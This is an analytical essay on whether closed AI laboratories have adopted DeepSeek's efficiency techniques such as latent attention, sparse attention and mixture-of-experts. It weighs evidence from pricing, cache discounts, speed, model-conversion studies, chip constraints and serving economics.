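Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about four-fold a year. V3 was also behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, by a factor he put at about two on the same scale. Training V3 for an eighth of their cost would therefore have been normal progress.

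This calculation is about training. The essay's one comparison for serving is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. At that pace, prices would fall four- to six-fold in the 9 to 12 months that had passed since Sonnet's training, and the factor of two for quality raises the expected gap to 8- to 13-fold. V3's standard prices were about an eleventh of Sonnet's for input and a fourteenth for output, close to the trend. But the two models were released only six months apart, and over six months the same reasoning predicts about a five-fold gap, which would make V3 two to three times cheaper than expected.

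Amodei heads a competitor and was arguing in the essay for stricter export controls, so his concessions to DeepSeek are more credible than his criticisms. He credits DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in managing the KV cache and in pushing MoE further than before. He expected American laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency methods soon "to the extent that" they had not already discovered them, which leaves open whether Anthropic had. He also predicted that American companies would match DeepSeek's costs without copying it, because their own methods were improving at the usual rate.

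At an event in Paris that February, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called DeepSeek's model probably the best work to have come out of China, but saw no new scientific advance in it, only known techniques. He was largely right about mixture-of-experts, a field that Google researchers had largely developed, but not about attention. Multi-query attention and GQA shrink the cache by making heads share keys and values. MLA, which was new in published work when DeepSeek introduced it in May 2024, shrinks the cache without this sharing. Moonshot, Z.ai and SK Telecom later took the design from DeepSeek, which they would hardly have needed to do if an equivalent had already been published.

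DeepSeek Sparse Attention appeared with V3.2 later in 2025, after Hassabis's remark, so it does not bear directly on what he said. Limiting attention to part of the text was already an old idea by then, and GPT-3 had done it with alternating windows. DeepSeek's contribution was the learned indexer, which can select tokens from anywhere in the text.

Google, OpenAI or Anthropic may have found something like MLA before DeepSeek published it in May 2024 and kept it secret, but none has shown that it did. The leaders' remarks therefore don't establish that closed models already used DeepSeek's attention designs. The published models don't establish it either, since gpt-oss uses GQA.

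### Working back from speed

A smaller model can run faster because a chip has less to read from memory for each token, but a provider can also speed up any model by putting fewer users in each batch. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell this as an option. OpenAI's Fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price, with no change in the quality of the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports the same terms for Opus 5. An estimate of a model's size based on speed alone could therefore be wrong by at least a factor of 2.5. Faster chips, shorter queues and better drafting add to the uncertainty.

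Speed and price together are a little more informative. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 generates responses over 30% faster than Opus 5. In SemiAnalysis's tests of R1 on a GB200 rack, raising the speed for each user by a third, from 75 to 100 tokens a second, made each token 38% more expensive to produce. If Claude behaves at all similarly, making Opus 5.5 faster by shrinking its batches while cutting the price by 20% would have left Anthropic with a much thinner margin. A gain in efficiency is the simpler explanation, and it agrees with Anthropic's statement about compute. The gain could still come from chips or software, and if "faster" refers to whole responses, shorter answers would account for part of the speedup.

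### Working back from cache discounts

The price of cached input seems a more promising clue, because the provider mostly has to store and load the KV cache, whose size depends on the attention design. A steep discount might therefore indicate a small cache. Open-weight models offer a way to test this, since their cache sizes are known or can be estimated. The prices for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's published price sheet.

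| Model | Cached input price as a share of the normal input price | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25% | 70 KB |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2% | 3.5 KB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 2% | 0.9 KB |
| Kimi K3 | 10% | about 28 KB |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | not disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.5% | not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10% | not disclosed |
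| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | not disclosed |

In the open-weight rows, larger caches roughly go with smaller discounts. If the same pattern held for Fable 5.1, its cache would be a few kilobytes per token, close to V4-Flash's, which would mean that Anthropic's attention design was as efficient as DeepSeek's.

The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. DeepSeek's cache shrank four-fold between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, but the discount stayed the same. OpenAI halved the cached price within a week, between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. That is far too little time to train a model with a new kind of attention, although OpenAI could have had one ready. Anthropic seems to set its cache-writing charges by a rule rather than by measurement. On both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price.

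The discounted prices can also be high enough to cover a wasteful design. Suppose Fable 5.1 needed 516 KB of cache per token, as Llama 3.1 405B does. A million cached tokens would take up 516 GB, which a server could load in about 13 seconds at 40 GB a second. At $16 an hour for eight GPUs, those 13 seconds would cost about 6 cents even if the chips did nothing else, and Anthropic charges 25 cents. The same design would lose money at the one cent OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Luna, which would cover a cache of at most about 90 KB per token. A small model with ordinary GQA could still fit within that limit, and the limit doesn't apply if OpenAI keeps recent conversations in faster memory.

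### Leaks and benchmark patterns

Some outside accounts also estimate a model's size. TechTalks' *A few interesting observations on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) suggests, from benchmark results and leaked details, that Gemini 3 Flash has about a trillion parameters and activates very few of them. The article warns that it contains a lot of speculation. Its best-supported claim is that Gemini 3 Flash builds on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has confirmed is a sparse MoE model. The size is a guess, and distillation could also explain the benchmark results. Distillation lets a small model perform like a much larger one, and Google says it used the technique for earlier Flash models.

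## Reasons a closed laboratory would or would not adopt the designs

The companies haven't disclosed enough to show whether Claude, GPT or Gemini uses DeepSeek's attention designs. The laboratories' incentives and constraints are easier to examine, and each argument about them has an implication that outsiders can check.

### How designs spread between laboratories

DeepSeek publishes its methods, weights and much of its code, so a closed laboratory can copy them for free. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI describes other ways that ideas spread: researchers gossip, they change employers, and rivals reconstruct methods from public information. It gives two examples of reconstruction. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories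 also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

Epoch AI asked whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can catch up, so its examples mostly show ideas moving from the leaders to laboratories with less computing power. It adds that ideas also move the other way, especially when the laboratories with less computing power publish their models. Ideas probably move faster in that direction, because nobody has to guess how a published model works. Even without being able to see how closed models work, open models matched the first closed model of the reasoning era after 8.5 months and the first of the agentic era after 4.8 months, according to Cloutier and colleagues. MLA has been public since May 2024, so closed laboratories have had two and a half years to try it.

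A laboratory that copies a design still has to run experiments and train a new model, which takes about three months in Epoch AI's illustration. Closed laboratories have had many chances to do this. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI or Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, though many of these were probably updates that kept an earlier architecture.

Laboratories that are short of chips also have a strong reason to save computing power. Anthropic rented expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI rewrote its GPU programs for a 20% saving. A company willing to do that would probably consider a design that needs 3.6 times less cache per layer than eight-group GQA.

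Epoch AI also argues that a laboratory with huge training runs may prefer a familiar recipe because it loses more when an unproven design fails, while a shortage of chips pushes smaller laboratories towards riskier ideas. OpenAI's gpt-oss fits this account, since it used GQA and a window pattern from GPT-3 more than a year after DeepSeek published MLA. But the two gpt-oss models are fairly small and free to download, so OpenAI may have chosen differently for its closed models.

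### Copying and separate invention

The clearest sign that a laboratory invented a design separately would be a disclosure that came before DeepSeek's publication, or too soon after it for copying. OpenAI published models with 4-bit experts eight months before DeepSeek did, and Google announced mixture-of-experts for Gemini 1.5 a month after DeepSeek's first paper on the subject. A different solution to the same problem would also suggest separate invention. For example, MLA needs a separate 64-number key for word order, and a laboratory that invented its own compressed cache might have handled word order another way.

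Copying leaves other traces, such as a citation or the same arbitrary numbers. Z.ai cites DeepSeek, and the cache in its MLA test models stores 576 numbers per layer, as V3's does. Outsiders can't check a closed model for these details, and its price and speed would be the same whether the laboratory copied the design or developed it independently.

Even with access to a closed model's weights, it would sometimes be unclear whether its laboratory had copied a design or invented it independently. Epoch AI compares the spread of ideas to the four-minute mile: once one laboratory succeeds, others know it is possible and try harder. A closed laboratory could have read that MLA works, revived a shelved project of its own and ended up with a different formula. It would also have a reason to claim that it had the idea first. The distinction affects credit but not cost, since a copied design and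 an invented one save the same amount.

### Converting a finished model to latent attention

A laboratory can't simply switch a deployed model to a new kind of attention, because the model's weights were trained with the old kind. In a test reported in *GLM-5*, Z.ai limited attention in every other layer of a 9B model to the last 4,096 tokens, without further training. The model's score on RULER, the long-text test, barely changed at 4,000 tokens but fell from 75.3 to 6.5 at 128,000.

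Researchers have tried to convert finished models to MLA with a short period of extra training, which costs far less than training a new model. The methods differ in detail, but they share three steps:

1. They remove the rotation that encodes word order from most of each key, because MLA can cache only unrotated numbers in its latent vector. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Economical Inference*, keep the rotation where it affects the attention scores most.
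2. They split the old key and value matrices into one matrix that compresses a token and others that expand it again. The original version of *TransMLA* proves that this split is exact if the cache stays the same size. Quality suffers when the compressed list gets shorter, which is the purpose of the conversion.
3. They train the converted model on a small amount of text to repair the damage.

| Study | Starting model | Cache removed | Extra training tokens | Change in average score |
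|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | SmolLM 135M, GQA | 87.5% | 2.25 billion | −3.3 |
| Ji and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, standard attention | 87.5% | 6 billion | −1.3 |
| Meng and Pan | Llama 3 8B, GQA | 72% | 30 billion | 0.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GQA and MoE | 69% | 1.2 billion | −1.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GQA and MoE | 81% | 2 billion | −4.1 |

The scores are averages over multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Ji and Wang compared each converted model with an unconverted copy that got the same extra training, while Meng and Pan compared theirs with the original model. Meng and Pan's average shows no loss because gains on other tests offset a drop on MMLU from 62.1 to 57.6.

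Conversion saves less on recent models than the best-known figures suggest. The final version of *TransMLA* reports removing 93% of Llama 2 7B's cache and running it ten times as fast on 8,000-token texts "while maintaining meaningful output". Llama 2 7B uses standard attention and caches 8,192 numbers per layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses GQA and caches 1,024, so switching to V3's 576 removes only 44%. When Wang and colleagues tested TransMLA's 93% conversion before any repair training, Llama 2's score on LongBench, a set of questions about long documents, fell from 27.4 to 0.7. *TransMLA* reports that 6 billion tokens of training restore comparable performance.

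Wang and colleagues' work is the most relevant to a closed laboratory, because their largest model is an MoE model. They froze the experts and the router and trained only 1.6% of the weights, which kept the load on the experts about as even as before. With 69% of the cache removed, the model scored only 0.13 points below the unconverted copy on LongBench. The extra training had lowered that copy's score by about three points compared with the original Qwen model. Qwen's training data is not public, but a closed laboratory would have its own data and might avoid that loss.

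The speed gains also depend on how much quality the laboratory gives up. With 16,000-token prompts and answers on an H200, a cache of V3's size gave 1.45 times the throughput of GQA. The paper's headline figure of 5.35 times needed a cache with a third as many numbers per layer, stored in 8 bits. With that cache, the LongBench score was 26.9, against 32.7 for the original.

### Adding sparse attention to a finished model

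Sparse attention is easier to add to a trained model, and two developers have done it at full scale. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek started from a finished V3.1 base model and froze everything except the indexer, which it trained to match the model's own attention. It then trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens, 6.4% as many as V3's original training used, with each token attending to 2,048 selected tokens. Z.ai needed only about 23 billion tokens to add sparse attention to GLM-5.

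The computing cost is small for a large laboratory. V3's final training run cost $5.576 million at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed, so training on 943.7 billion tokens at the same cost per token would cost about $360,000. Long training texts cost more per token, and a closed model may be several times larger. Even at 30 times that price, the total would be about $11 million, roughly a thousandth of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026.

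Timing is a bigger obstacle than cost. DeepSeek and Z.ai both added sparse attention to a base model, then ran the later training stages that turn it into an assistant. A closed laboratory that added it to an existing model would have to repeat those stages and check the result for safety and quality, so it would probably save the change for its next model.

A closed laboratory may be able to adopt sparse attention without retraining its model. *A Unified Sparse Attention via Multi-Granularity Compression* (2025) argues that sparse attention learned in training can't speed up an existing dense model, and that a selector trained on text rarely works on video. Operators therefore prefer methods they can apply to a finished model. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) tests one such method on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Without further training, the model scored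 98, 100, 94 and 93 on four tasks, compared with 100, 100, 99 and 96 with ordinary attention. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights didn't improve the results. The losses from sparse attention were small, but the model has only 4 billion parameters and eight layers with full attention, so the method might behave differently in a much larger model.

### Different chips favour different designs

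DeepSeek developed V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips (400 GB a second instead of 900). MLA suits this hardware because it keeps a conversation's cache small enough for one GPU to hold and do all the attention work without sending data to other GPUs. Closed laboratories use rack-scale Nvidia systems, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and some of DeepSeek's choices may not suit these.

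Meng and Pan measured how much the best choice depends on the setup by running MLA and GQA attention programs with 128 conversations of 8,192 tokens each. The table shows the throughput of each GPU's attention step in thousands of tokens per second.

| Chip | How the attention work is divided | MLA | GQA, 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | One GPU does it all | 261 | 75 |
| H800 | Split over eight GPUs | 313 | 558 |
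| H20 | One GPU does it all | 47 | 101 |
| H20 | Split over eight GPUs | 95 | 742 |

MLA beats GQA only in the setup closest to DeepSeek's own. The results for conversations split over several GPUs leave out the time the GPUs need to exchange data. The two attention programs also come from different developers, so part of the gap is due to software. Even so, GQA may be a reasonable choice for a laboratory that has fast links between GPUs and splits each conversation over several of them to answer faster.

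The settings within MLA also depend on the chip. Z.ai says that DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads to suit the H800 and calls that number "inappropriate for other hardware". Z.ai therefore used fewer heads in GLM-5, which it adapted to seven families of Chinese chips. A closed laboratory could tune MLA to its own chips in the same way, so this dependence is not a reason to reject the design.

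A design made partly for one chip can work well on another. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei hardware has served part of DeepSeek's traffic since the launch. V4-Pro also runs well on Nvidia's racks, whose fast internal network makes wide expert groups more attractive to a closed laboratory than they were to DeepSeek on H800s.

New designs need new software. Only Nvidia's and Huawei's platforms ran V4 properly when it came out. V4 also has several kinds of cache entry that differ in size, so vLLM's engineers had to write complicated rules to store them without wasting memory. A laboratory that uses TPUs or Trainium would have to do similar work itself. Some of DeepSeek's methods should carry over, because both chips, like the Ascend 950, have separate communication hardware that helps them transfer data while they compute.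 The cost of writing the software may also be falling, because OpenAI was able to use GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite its own GPU programs.

### Spending the savings on something else

A laboratory can adopt an efficient design without lowering its prices. In a January 2025 essay quoted by BGR, Amodei predicted that American and Chinese laboratories would use DeepSeek's efficiency methods to train better models costing billions of dollars. Z.ai did something similar on a smaller scale. It says sparse attention let it expand GLM-5 to 744B parameters, twice as many as GLM-4.5, and train it on more text.

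The prices of closed models partly fit this pattern. Anthropic kept Fable's input and output prices the same when it replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, while the prices of the smallest models from OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 90% over 2026 for short prompts. The laboratories may be using their savings to improve their top models and cut the prices of their smallest ones, but outsiders can't confirm this without knowing the models' sizes.

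Distillation can also cut costs without changing the attention design. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1, which has 37B active parameters. According to scores from Epoch AI, the 7B version, with less than a fifth as many active parameters, scored 92.8 on the mathematics test MATH, against 97.3 for R1. It did much worse on AIME, a harder mathematics competition (55.5 against 79.8), and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (49.1 against 71.5). Distillation is therefore an effective way to cut costs for routine work but can't replace efficient serving of the largest models.

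MLA may also be less useful in small distilled models. Raschka reports hearing from colleagues that MLA works well only in models above about 100B parameters and that GQA is better below that size. This is hearsay, and Zadouri and colleagues found almost no difference between MLA and GQA at 1.47B parameters.

### Mazurek's argument about margins and traffic

In June 2026 Piotr Mazurek, who writes about the economics of inference, argued that American prices reflect profit margins, not serving costs, and that sparse models are cheaper to serve at very high traffic. If so, closed laboratories may already serve their models about as cheaply as DeepSeek does and charge more. One reply is that such margins show customers are overcharged.

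Expert parallelism needs enough traffic to keep its GPUs busy, and DeepSeek's figures suggest how much. The smallest decode group DeepSeek recommends for V4.1-Flash has 64 GPUs. At 12,800 output tokens a second per GPU, the group generates about 71 billion tokens a day. If output is 1% of all tokens, as in agent work, filling the group takes about 7 trillion input and output tokens a day. That total falls to about 0.3 trillion if output is 22%, as in DeepSeek's February 2025 traffic.

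Large providers can reach these levels. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Both companies split their traffic among several models, but each could still fill at least a few such groups. Mazurek's point therefore explains why a small host can't match a large laboratory's costs, but it explains less about cost differences between large providers, because extra traffic saves little once the groups are full.

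In this reply, prices are accepted to be far above serving costs, and the only dispute is whether that is fair. That depends on which costs a price should cover. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, despite the 85% margin often quoted for it, because it also paid for training, research and staff. Customers who want only today's model can reasonably feel they are paying for the next one. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that competition was already reducing any excess.

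A laboratory with high margins and more demand than it can meet gains far more from an efficient design than the saving in cost. If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, halving the cost adds only 7.5 cents of profit. But when chips are scarce, the same improvement also frees half of them to serve other paying customers, which could bring in another dollar of revenue.

### Which techniques transfer

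The table sorts the main techniques by what a closed laboratory would need in order to use them, and lists any public sign that a closed laboratory already uses each one.

| Technique | What adoption requires | Public sign of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Works with any model** | | |
| Separate prefill and decode machines, stored caches, overlapped scheduling | Software | OpenAI describes reusing stored prompts and routing requests by cache |
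| Speculative decoding | A small draft module, trained separately | OpenAI reports a gain of more than 15% |
| **Needs training** | | |
| Mixture-of-experts | A new model | Google confirms it for Gemini |
| 4-bit expert weights with little loss | Later training stages with rounded weights | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Sparse attention with a learned indexer | 20 billion to 944 billion more tokens, then the later training stages | None |
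| MLA | A new model, or a conversion that usually costs some quality | None |
| Merged or shared cache entries, and prefill with half the layers | A new model | None |
| **Depends on chips or traffic** | | |
| Expert groups of 64 to 128 chips | A fast network and enough requests to fill the batches | OpenAI mentions balancing work across sub-networks |
| The number of attention heads in MLA | A match between the chip's arithmetic and memory speeds | None |
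| DeepInfer's GPU programs | V4.1-Flash on Nvidia Blackwell or Huawei Ascend 950 chips | None |

MLA and a learned indexer require new weights, so customers would first see any savings from them in a new release such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. Those savings would not explain a price cut to an existing model, like the one for GPT-5.6 Luna in July.
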